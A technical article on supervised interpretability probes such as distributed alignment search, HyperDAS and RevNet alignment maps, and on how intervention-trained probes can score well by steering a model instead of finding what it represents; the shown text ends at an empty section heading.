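# Keeping supervised interpretability probes from steering the models they study

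## What a supervised probe is and how it can come to steer a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, most often a large language model. Such a model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation or hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 components. Nobody assigned meanings to these components, and a single one usually plays a part in several concepts, so researchers have to search for how the model represents something like which country a city is in.

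A supervised probe, one tool for that search, is a function that learns from labelled examples to find a named concept in activations. The network under study, called the target model, stays frozen, which means its weights do not change while the probe trains. Some probes only take measurements. Others edit the activations and learn from what the target model then outputs. These probes can score well by pushing the model towards the right answer without finding how it represents anything. Researchers have proposed several constraints to prevent this.

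### Probes that only read

The ordinary probe comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio. They took the activation h at each layer of an image classifier and fitted

f(h) = softmax(W h + b)

where the matrix W and the vector b belong to the probe, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the classes. Gradients from the probe stop before they reach the network, so fitting the probe leaves the network as it was. Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers. On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier ones do. They contain it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

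The method also works on language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that uses the layer-12 activations of Llama-3-8B to predict whether a statement is true. The classifier was 94% accurate on a test set of unambiguous truths and lies.

A probe like this cannot change the target model's behaviour, because nothing it computes goes back into the model. Its 94% accuracy at detecting truth shows that information about truth is present and easy to extract, but it doesn't show whether the later layers use that information.

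One way to find out is to push along the direction that the probe has found. This is steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, and its plainest form adds a fixed vector:

h → h + a·v

Here v is a direction, often the probe's own weight vector, and a is a strength that the researcher picks. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried this on ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, in four models from GPT-2-small to Llama-3-8B. All their probes reached 100% accuracy on test data but needed large edits to have much effect when used as steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations in the training sentences. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a non-linear probe could read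 five families of factual concepts in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, but steering there had no effect.

Part of the explanation is geometric and applies even when the probe is correct. Suppose a concept shifts only the first coordinate of a two-number activation, and both coordinates carry nearly the same random noise. The best way to read the concept is to subtract the second coordinate from the first, because the noise then mostly cancels. So the read direction, along which the probe measures, is close to (1, −1). But when the concept changes, the activation moves along (1, 0). A researcher who steers along (1, −1) therefore also changes the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

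Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much this matters in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher varies. A small λ corrects strongly for the noise, while a very large one gives back Δμ itself. They compared the directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to Δμ than reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A good read direction is therefore not in general a good write direction, the direction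 along which an edit changes the activation.

It also matters whether the edit's effect is measured in the probe's reading or in the model's text. *RAPTOR* (2026) reuses probe vectors for steering, and one of its measures of success is whether the probe's own probability for the concept then reaches 0.9999. Control is nearly perfect on that measure, but adding enough of a linear probe's weight vector to an activation always raises that probe's reading, whether or not the model's text changes. Some settings needed a strength of up to 249, while the medians were between about 4 and 12.

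### Probes that learn from the effect of an edit

To find directions on which the model's behaviour depends, it makes sense to train a probe on that behaviour directly. An intervention-trained probe edits an activation, and the target model's resulting output is the probe's training signal.

The edit is usually an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the target model on two texts, a base input and a counterfactual input, then replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the counterfactual activation and lets the base run continue from there. The new values come from a second run so that they are values a real input produces. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that most conceivable edits would set the model to values that no input ever produces.

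The "part" need not be a set of individual components. It can be any subspace, and the edited activation is then

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_c − R h_b)

where h_b is the base activation, h_c is the counterfactual activation, and R is a matrix whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length one. Multiplying by R measures an activation along those rows. The bracket is the difference between the two measurements, and Rᵀ turns that difference back into a full-sized vector.

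In a two-dimensional example, R has one row, (1, 1)/√2, and the base and counterfactual activations are h_b = (1, 0) and h_c = (0, 3). Their components along R are 1/√2 and 3/√2, which differ by √2. The edit adds √2 times R to the base activation, giving (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). This edited state has the counterfactual activation's component along R, 3/√2, and keeps the base activation's component along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, which is 1/√2.

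The plain steering edit h + a·v reaches the same state with v = (1, 1)/√2 and a = √2. For a single direction, the two operations have the same form but differ in what sets the strength a. In steering, the researcher chooses a and could set it to 10, which would give a state near (8.1, 7.1), whereas in an interchange intervention the counterfactual run determines it. This limits the edit, though perhaps less than it seems to, because (2, 1) is neither of the two original states and the formula does not guarantee that the model ever produces it.

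Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the method that learns R. It comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first writes down a hypothesised algorithm for the task, with named intermediate variables. Because the algorithm is fully known, one can compute what it would output on the base input if one of its variables took its value from the counterfactual input instead. That output becomes the label y, and the loss is

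L = CE( M[h_b ← h_b + Rᵀ(R h_c − R h_b)](x_b), y )

M[…](x_b) is the target model's output on the base input x_b with the edit in place. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on y. Gradient descent updates only R, using gradients backpropagated through the frozen target model.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS. An invertible function, called the alignment map, converts the activation to new coordinates. The swap takes place in those coordinates, and the inverse function converts the result back. In standard DAS, the alignment map is a rotation.

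This loss doesn't measure how the target model behaves without edits, so gradient descent can learn any R that raises the probability of y. This gives an intervention-trained probe its advantage over one that only reads activations, but it also means the probe can end up steering the model.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and the RAVEL scores

The usual score for DAS is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the target model gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.

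Geiger and colleagues first tried it on a small network that they had trained to compare pairs. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct answer is "true" when the two pairs match in kind: both equal, or both unequal. The natural algorithm first works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. For that hypothesis DAS found a subspace of the first layer with an IIA of 100%, where a brute-force search over groups of neurons got no further than 60%. For a rival hypothesis, in which the intermediate variable is just the identity of the first object, DAS stayed between 49% and 55% on a task where guessing gives 50%. This counts in favour of the method, since the same search on the same network succeeded with one hypothesis and failed with another. (Those IIA figures are for the training data. Later work usually reports IIA on new pairs.)

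IIA alone doesn't measure whether an edit changes only what it should. Replacing the entire activation will often change the output as predicted, but it will also change everything else. Huang and colleagues' RAVEL benchmark partly addresses this by also testing whether an edit preserves the attributes it should not change. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes.

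In one example of the scoring, the base input is "Albert Einstein studied the field of", which the model should complete with "physics", and the counterfactual input is a sentence that mentions Marie Curie. If a probe has produced a subspace for *field of study*, swapping that subspace should change the answer to "chemistry". If the subspace is for *birth year* instead, the answer should stay "physics", because the question was not about birth years.

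The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the counterfactual entity's value. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave an attribute alone when it was not the target, averaged over all the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. Huang and colleagues compared a range of methods on Llama-2-7B by Disentangle score, in per cent, once with entities absent from training and once with prompt templates absent from training:

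| Method | Training signal | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Linear probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | outputs after edits that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, plus edits that should not change it | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Training on behaviour beat training on labels, but a score near 50 is weak evidence that a method works. An edit that does nothing gets a Cause score of 0 and, wherever the model answers correctly unaided, an Iso score of 100, which averages to 50. The last two rows differ because the plain DAS loss rewards only Cause, while multi-task DAS adds a loss term for Iso. In the experiments, editing the subspace that plain DAS learned for any attribute of a city also changed the city's continent and time zone. Multi-task DAS separates most attributes much better,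 but it still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods failed on the same pairs, so the entanglement may well be a property of Llama-2.

### How a good score can come without a finding

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends DAS with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another function, in this case the probe's edit for a concept described in words. This makes it a much more powerful learner than a single rotation. Sun, Huang and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on DAS and RAVEL, wrote that if supervised methods get "too much power, we run the risk of false-positive signals", and that such methods may inject new information into the model instead of uncovering what is there.

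Two different failures can produce a false positive. In overfitting, the probe learns the task itself. For example, a large probe for *country*, given an activation that identifies the city, can memorise in its own weights that Paris goes with France and Osaka with Japan. It can then reach high accuracy even if the target model never connects cities with countries. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features to draw on could fit arbitrary labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. An intervention-trained probe can also compute the correct answer itself and then choose an edit that produces it.

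In steering, an edit produces the right output by a route that the target model does not use. Suppose a toy model's answer depends on the sum of two coordinates, but the second is zero on every real input, so the model computes its answer using only the first. Adding a large enough number to the second coordinate still flips the answer, and a researcher who looked only at answers would conclude that the second coordinate carries the concept. An interchange intervention on that coordinate alone prevents this simple form of steering, because it replaces the coordinate's value with the value from a run on another real input, which is also zero.

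Overfitting and steering are different problems, and a test that detects one may miss the other. A probe that has memorised a list of cities tends to fail on cities outside the list, but a vector that makes the model answer "Asia" may do so for every city, including those that were not in the training data.

A high intervention score alone is not enough to tell either failure from a true finding, because the score depends only on outputs. Two edits that lead to the same outputs on the test pairs get the same IIA, whatever happens between the edit and the output. In an extreme case, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% IIA on a language task with randomly initialised models, using alignment maps without the usual restriction to linear functions.

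The original DAS experiments include a milder case. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, after fine-tuning it on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The hypothesised variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". DAS found a subspace for it in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. The subspace therefore represented the two words' identities, from which later layers could still work out the relation, rather than entailment itself. In the network that compares pairs, the same check stayed at about 50%, so the equality variable did not split in this way. The second experiment was needed to distinguish the two cases because both networks had a perfect IIA on the main test.

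A single IIA figure is an average, so it can also hide inputs for which the hypothesis fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) starts from a finished DAS alignment and links two inputs only when swapping between them works in both directions. Clusters in the resulting graph separate the inputs for which the hypothesis holds from those for which it does not.

Recent work still uses the stronger reading of IIA. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to how models choose pronouns, states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) instead describes DAS as testing whether a hypothesis reproduces the model's behaviour under one specified family of interventions. That description seems safer, because a claim about the model's ordinary computation requires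 further assumptions about what the probe could and could not have done.

### When steering is the purpose

Some researchers welcome the overlap between reading a model and controlling it. Bhalla and colleagues think a tool should do both, and call intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability". They argue that people mostly want explanations so they can act on them, such as by removing a bias or making a model safer, and that an explanation is hard to check if it doesn't allow a successful edit. They therefore put several interpretability methods into one scheme. The method translates an activation into named features, a researcher changes one feature, and the method translates the result back. They grade each method on whether the intended change appears in the text and whether the text stays coherent.

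The same machinery can certainly steer a model. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), from a group that overlaps heavily with the HyperDAS team, simplified the HyperDAS design and presented it openly as a steering tool. Its hypernetwork takes an instruction, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", along with the target model's activations, and outputs a vector to add to those activations. It trains with cross-entropy on the desired output while the target model stays frozen, much as DAS does. On 500 instructions held out from training, the best version scored 0.934 with Gemma-2-9B on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.091 for putting the instruction in the prompt.

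If the goal is only to make Gemma write C++, the added vector need not resemble anything Gemma computes by itself. Steering becomes a problem when a researcher reports it as interpretation by presenting the vector as a faithful feature, meaning a direction or subspace that the target model itself uses for the concept in its normal computation. A steering score of 0.934 does not establish that the model uses the vector this way.

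## Restricting which tokens a probe may edit and what it may see

Distributed alignment search learns which subspace to edit, but the researcher still has to choose the layer and the token in advance. For a prompt such as "Vienna is in", the researcher must decide whether to look for the country at the first piece of "Vienna", the last piece or a later word. In their RAVEL baselines, Huang and colleagues always used the last token of the entity's name. This is the first position where a Llama model has the whole name available, because each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. They called this choice a simplification and expected the best methods to consider other tokens too.

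HyperDAS, by Sun and colleagues, trains a hypernetwork to choose both the tokens and the subspace automatically, with Llama-3-8B as the target model and RAVEL as the benchmark. This extra freedom made it possible to score well through shortcuts, and much of the design is meant to prevent that.

### From a description to an edit

HyperDAS takes three texts: a description of the concept ("the country of a city"), a base input ("Vienna is in") and a counterfactual input ("I love Paris"). The target model runs on the two inputs, and the hypernetwork, a transformer like Llama but with only eight blocks, processes the description. Each block uses attention, which gathers a weighted mix of information from several positions, first on the description, then on the base run's activations and then on the counterfactual run's, across all layers of the target model. The output is a single vector e that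 encodes the concept and information from both runs.

HyperDAS then scores every pairing of a base token b with a counterfactual token c. A linear map compresses the two activations into one vector, and a comparison with e turns that vector into a score. The scores form a matrix G with one row per base token and one column per counterfactual token, plus an extra column for leaving the base token alone. Each row adds up to 1. From these weights, HyperDAS mixes a source activation for each base token:

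m_b = G(b, none)·h_b + Σ_c G(b, c)·h_c

If the row for "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", puts all its weight on "Paris", then m_b is the activation at "Paris". If all the weight is in the extra column, m_b equals h_b and the edit changes nothing.

The edit itself has the same form as in DAS, with the mixture in place of a single counterfactual activation:

h_b → h_b + Rᵀ(R m_b − R h_b)

R has 128 rows, while the activation has 4,096 components. HyperDAS obtains R by reflecting a learned starting matrix. The reflection depends on e and keeps the rows perpendicular.

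The training labels follow RAVEL's scoring, in which the answer should change when the description matches the question in the base input and stay the same otherwise. Multi-task DAS learns from the same two kinds of example, which makes it a natural baseline, but it always edits the last token of the name. Training HyperDAS for one epoch on the country attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training multi-task DAS. However, one HyperDAS model can cover all 23 attributes, and at that scale it needs 68 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 110 for multi-task DAS.

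### Hiding the question from the probe

Suppose the base input is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the counterfactual input is "I love Paris" and the target concept is latitude. A faithful probe would swap the latitude subspace and leave the country unchanged, so the model should still answer "Austria".

HyperDAS learned an easier solution. Its attention reached the word "country", which did not match the latitude in the description, so it put its weight in the extra column and made no edit. This guarantees a good Iso score without any latitude subspace. When the attributes do match, the probe can swap any amount, because that example does not check the other attributes. The Iso test then no longer measures whether the subspace is specific to one concept.

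Sun and colleagues address this by masking every base token from the mention of the attribute onwards, so the hypernetwork can neither attend to those tokens nor edit them. This is effective because the model processes text from left to right, so the activation at "Vienna" cannot depend on the word "country" later in the sentence.

Their ablations, in which they removed one part of HyperDAS at a time, give some indication of how well the mask works. The full model's row matches its result for cities. Scores are in per cent:

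| Version | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyperDAS | 70.8 | 93.9 | 82.4 |
| No attention from the hypernetwork to the two runs | 68.2 | 83.9 | 76.1 |
| No subspace: swaps the entire activation | 0.8 | 97.4 | 49.1 |
| No hypernetwork: looks up one vector per concept | 15.1 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

The version without a subspace is the most informative about whether the mask works. If it could still detect which attribute the prompt asks for, it could score well on both tests by swapping the whole activation when the attributes match and doing nothing otherwise. But its Cause score was 0.8, which means it hardly ever changed an answer. A probe that cannot distinguish the two cases has to treat them alike, and never swapping is then better than always swapping, because the training data for cities contain 49,500 examples in which the answer should stay the same and 34,899 in which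 it should change. So the mask seems to work, unless this version failed to train.

A smaller leak is still possible. Removing the hypernetwork's attention to the two runs lowered Cause by 2.6 points but Iso, the score that the shortcut had inflated, by 10. Access to the runs may help the hypernetwork fit the subspace to a particular city, which would explain the drop without a leak. However, some RAVEL prompts mention the attribute before the entity. One gives the time zone of Los Angeles as an example and then continues with "Time zone in" and the city in question, so the activation at that city's name can already depend on the words "time zone". A mask that starts after the name would let this information through, while one that starts at the first mention of the attribute would also hide the name.

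The lookup version scored 31.0, well below the 50 or so that a probe would get by never editing. The lookup version may have been unable to find suitable tokens. Its use of a fixed subspace for each concept probably doesn't explain the low score, because multi-task DAS also uses one and reaches about 67 on cities.

HyperSteer, the steering tool that simplifies this design, shows how much access can improve performance when nothing restricts the edit. With Gemma-2-9B, on instructions held out from training, it scored 0.633 when the hypernetwork received only the instruction, 0.760 when it also received the text of the prompt, and 0.934 when it could attend to the target model's activations. Removing the corresponding attention from HyperDAS barely changed its Cause score. This suggests that HyperDAS's hypernetwork was not mainly computing answers from what it could attend to, though the comparison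 is loose because HyperDAS still uses activations from both runs to score its token pairs.

The hypernetworks' starting weights provide another small piece of evidence. In a small test with Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer's score on unseen instructions rose from 0.582 to 0.623 when its hypernetwork started as a copy of a pretrained language model. Starting HyperDAS from a copy of Llama-3-8B made no significant difference to the training loss on cities, even though such a copy already associates cities with their countries. If HyperDAS worked by recalling the answer from its own weights, that knowledge should probably have helped.

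### Forcing one-to-one pairs

Gradient descent needs soft weights because a hard choice of one token has no useful gradient. But soft weights also let the probe copy one activation to many places or blend many activations into a state that no single token had.

At test time, HyperDAS therefore snaps the matrix to hard choices. It keeps a pair only if its score is the highest in both its row and its column, sets that score to 1 and sets the other pair scores to 0. Base tokens without a pair stay as they were. To prepare the probe for this, Sun and colleagues added a sparsity loss during training. For each counterfactual token, let s_c be the sum of its weights over all base tokens. With C counterfactual tokens, the loss is

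L_sparse = (1/C) Σ_c p_c, where p_c = s_c if s_c > 1, and 0 otherwise

The loss has no weight during the first half of training. Its weight then rises steadily to 1.5.

Sun and colleagues compared three strengths of the sparsity loss on occupations. All three models reached a Disentangle score of about 94% with soft weights, so that score did not distinguish them. Without the sparsity loss, the probe copied the last token of the counterfactual occupation to most of the base tokens, which failed when snapping allowed only one-to-one pairs. With too much sparsity loss, the probe blended all the counterfactual activations and failed entirely after snapping. Sun and colleagues consider such blends closer to steering than to interpretation.

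Under this formula, a stronger sparsity loss can lead to more blending. With six base tokens and eight counterfactual tokens, a probe that copies one counterfactual token to all six base tokens has s_c = 6 for that token and a loss of 6/8 = 0.75. If it instead spreads each row evenly over the nine columns, every counterfactual token has s_c = 6/9, which is below the threshold, so the loss is zero. A single clean pair also has a loss of zero. The sparsity loss therefore discourages copying one token to many places but doesn't discourage an even blend, which only the snapping step rules out.

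Snapping may lower the score even at a good setting. In the main results, the model for occupations had a Cause score of 50.4 and an Iso score of 99.1, giving a Disentangle score of about 75. If this is the same model that scored 94 with soft weights, nearly 20 points came from edits that one-to-one swaps could not reproduce.

The one-to-one rule also allows multiple edits per prompt. HyperDAS selected more than one token 53% of the time, whereas multi-task DAS always edits one.

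### Reading and writing at the same token

Snapping limits how many tokens contribute to an edit, but not which tokens the values come from or which tokens they are written to. For three-token city names, HyperDAS took the value from the last token of the name in at least 95% of counterfactual prompts, but mostly wrote it to the second-to-last token of the name in the base prompt.

Sun and colleagues considered this suspicious. They reasoned that if a probe has located a concept, retrieving and setting it should involve the same features in the same place. They built a symmetric version that randomly flips the order in which the two activations of a pair enter the linear map, so the map cannot learn different standards for base and counterfactual tokens. This version favoured the last token of the name in both prompts.

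The table gives Cause and Iso for each entity type, with the average Disentangle score in the last row. Each method uses its best layer between 10 and 15.

| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | Asymmetric HyperDAS | Symmetric HyperDAS | Asymmetric, one model for all | Symmetric, one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 58.8 / 90.5 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
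| Nobel laureates | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 47.6 / 92.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupations | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 75.7 / 82.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
| Physical objects | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 92.9 / 94.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verbs | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 80.7 | 54.8 |

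(The 80.7 is the average that Sun and colleagues report. The scores in that column actually average 81.7.)

Symmetry removes almost all of HyperDAS's average advantage over multi-task DAS, mostly because of verbs, where Cause falls from 93.0 to 42.3. On the other four types, the asymmetric version averages 81.8, the symmetric version 80.5 and multi-task DAS 75.6. The symmetric version does slightly better than the asymmetric one on cities and physical objects. So outside verbs, HyperDAS keeps most of its lead without reading in one place and writing in another. It is unclear why verbs are so different. The experiments used only two verb attributes, the past tense and the singular form.

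The single symmetric model for all entity types mostly failed to change anything. Its Iso scores are all above 94, its Cause scores range from 2.0 to 21.6, and its average is close to the score of about 50 for never editing. This looks like a training failure rather than evidence that Llama lacks a shared place for reading and writing. On cities, for example, a symmetric model trained for that type alone reached a Cause score of 76.9.

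### Whether the unusual edit sites are discoveries

Sun and colleagues also recorded which tokens received the largest intervention weight at three of Llama's 32 layers, using city prompts. HyperDAS took values from the city's name in the counterfactual prompt at every layer, but the tokens it wrote them to varied much more. At layer 7 it chose seemingly random tokens and sometimes the marker that begins every text. At layer 15 it mostly wrote to the city's name, and at layer 29 it often chose punctuation in prompts written in JSON. Sun and colleagues describe these late-layer positions as unintuitive and "previously unknown to store attributes".

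The model processes tokens from left to right, so a probe cannot discover information about a city at positions before the city's name. Nothing comes before the marker at the beginning of a text, so its activation is the same in every prompt. In RAVEL's JSON prompts, the activation of an opening brace before the name may reflect earlier examples in the prompt, but not the name itself. If an edit at one of these tokens changes the answer, the probe is steering the model by supplying information that the model never keeps there for that city. However, the model could have moved information about the city to a quotation mark after the name, so a probe may have discovered something there.

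These cases also show a limit of the protection from interchange interventions. Swapping the opening marker's activation with the same marker's activation from another prompt would change nothing, because the two are identical. HyperDAS, however, can copy an activation from "Paris" to the marker. The inserted values come from a real run, but they are realistic only for the token that supplied them.

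The mask may have contributed to the edits at punctuation, which would mean that blocking one shortcut encouraged another. By layer 29, the model has probably moved much of the relevant information to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. The mask prevents the probe from editing those tokens, so it can only edit earlier ones.

The second-last token of a city's name is harder to judge. For some names, the first two pieces already identify the city, and the model may well represent its country there. For others, the city can't be identified without the last piece. Editing the second-last token also leaves the original activation at the last token in place, so later layers can use both. The scores on cities are consistent with this. The asymmetric version changes the target attribute less often than the symmetric one (70.8 against 76.9) but preserves the other attributes more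 often (93.9 against 90.9). Since the symmetric version has the slightly higher Disentangle score, the last token is the better candidate for where Llama stores the attribute. A read-only probe could test this further by predicting the country from the second-last token in unedited runs.

A successful edit is generally weak evidence of where a model encodes a behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted techniques for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at a given location. They found that optimal edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model, and concluded that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had reported a similar result for stored facts, using causal tracing, which corrupts the input and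 then restores individual activations to see which ones recover the answer. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in how well edits worked than the choice of layer alone.

HyperDAS has less freedom than an optimal edit, since its values come from a second run and it also has to preserve other attributes. But these constraints mainly limit what the probe inserts and do little to limit where it inserts it. A high score at a JSON brace is therefore almost no evidence that Llama stores countries in braces.

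The edits to city names at layer 15 have better support, because other results agree with them. Multi-task DAS, which always edits the last token of the name, also peaks around layer 15 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that the country subspace from multi-task DAS became more specific through the middle of the network. Its Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest.

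## Limiting the capacity of the map from activations to concepts

Even at the right token and layer, a probe must separate the part of the activation that carries the concept from the rest. It does this with the alignment map φ and its inverse φ⁻¹. The researcher assigns some of the map's coordinates to the concept, and an interchange intervention swaps only those.

Gradient descent trains the map φ on the target model's outputs, so a more flexible φ makes a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) easier to reach. Past some point, the score depends more on what φ has learned than on how the target model works.

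### From single neurons to reversible networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three classes of alignment map. The most restricted is the identity map, φ(h) = h, which requires the concept to be encoded in a group of individual neurons (components of the activation). This map has no parameters to train, so they built the group one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that reduced the loss most.

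An orthogonal map, φ(h) = Wh, rotates or reflects the activation. Standard DAS uses this map, on the assumption that concepts occupy linear subspaces. This class of maps still has many free parameters, since specifying a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation takes 128 × (4,096 − 128) = 507,904 numbers.

The most flexible class uses a reversible residual network, or RevNet. Each of its layers splits the activation into two halves, a and b, and computes

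a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. F and G can be complicated functions with no inverses of their own, but the layer as a whole is easy to undo: subtracting G(a′) from b′ gives b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ gives a. Researchers can raise the capacity of such a map gradually by adding layers or by making F and G wider.

All three classes are invertible, so if the probe swaps nothing, φ⁻¹ cancels φ and the target model runs as usual. Invertibility does much less to limit what happens after a swap.

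### Why an unlimited map can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts made of tokens.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses track of which input it received.
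- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the network produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody edits it.

These conditions are fairly weak for a language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet the second one, if rounding errors are ignored. The third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may have too few dimensions to make every token the top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice. The theorem applies even when every inserted value comes from a run on a real input, so interchange interventions alone don't prevent the problem.

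The proof builds φ as a kind of lookup table. Suppose the task is to name a city's country, and φ has two coordinates, the first of which should encode the country. If φ gives each city its own number and writes it in both coordinates, Vienna might become (17, 17) and Paris (42, 42). The first coordinate then determines the country, but only because it identifies the city.

Swapping the first coordinate from Paris into Vienna gives (42, 17). No real input has these coordinates, so φ⁻¹ can map them to any unused activation. The algorithm predicts the answer "France", and by the third assumption some activation makes the network output "France". Activations very close to it have the same effect, so there are infinitely many that work. The proof picks an unused one and does the same for every other mixed pair. Because the inputs are countable, there is always an unused activation left. For algorithms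 with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry information about earlier variables forward.

In this construction, the knowledge that Paris is in France can come entirely from φ. The target model only has to output "France" when φ⁻¹ puts it in a suitable state. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", because building such a map requires perfect information about the activations and the network. Their theorem proves that the map exists, but not that gradient descent can learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

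The fifth assumption matters only for runs without an edit, where φ cannot correct a wrong answer. When the two inputs differ, the lookup table supplies the answer whether or not the network could have computed it. IIA can therefore be perfect even if the network can't do the task.

### Alignments with networks that cannot do the task

To test whether gradient descent finds such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues used the pair-comparison task from the original DAS experiments, in which the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained the maps on a multi-layer perceptron with three layers of 16 neurons, which answered more than 99% of the questions correctly without edits. They tested three hypotheses about what the network computes as an intermediate step: whether each pair matches, whether the left pair matches, or a copy of the first object. They measured IIA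 on held-out data.

The identity map generally did worst. The layers where the network appeared to represent the equalities also depended on the class of map. With orthogonal maps, IIA for both equality hypotheses fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original experiments, which might suggest that the network represents the equalities mainly before that layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.

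On the same task, the most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% at the first layer of a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up. In the trained network, IIA rose with the number of coordinates assigned to each variable, so this number is also part of the probe's capacity.

Accuracy for the hypothesis that the network copies the first object stayed near 50% with all three classes of map, including the RevNet. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the RevNet's lack of capacity, because further experiments suggested that the activations contain the object's identity. This hypothesis probably requires a more capable map, because a swap means comparing the new first object with the old second one, which is harder than combining two yes-or-no values. A ten-layer RevNet therefore still has far less capacity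 than the unlimited map in the theorem.

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. In the task, called indirect object identification, the model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Replacing its value with the one from a text that repeats the first name should change the answer to "Kristi".

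Of the four sizes tested, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With RevNets at the middle layer, however, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random. The two small models aligned less well after training than before it, possibly because small models saturate late in training, when their activations crowd into a few directions and a map has more difficulty extracting the information it needs.

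In the 410-million-parameter model, the result depended on the map's capacity. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including step 0. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. At that stage the model may have been predicting common words mostly regardless of context, so edits to its activations would have had less effect. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely.

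This looks like a good argument for orthogonal maps, and Sutter and colleagues say they find it intuitively appealing but cannot justify it formally. They also found that the IIA of orthogonal maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

### What a tight limit misses and a loose one invents

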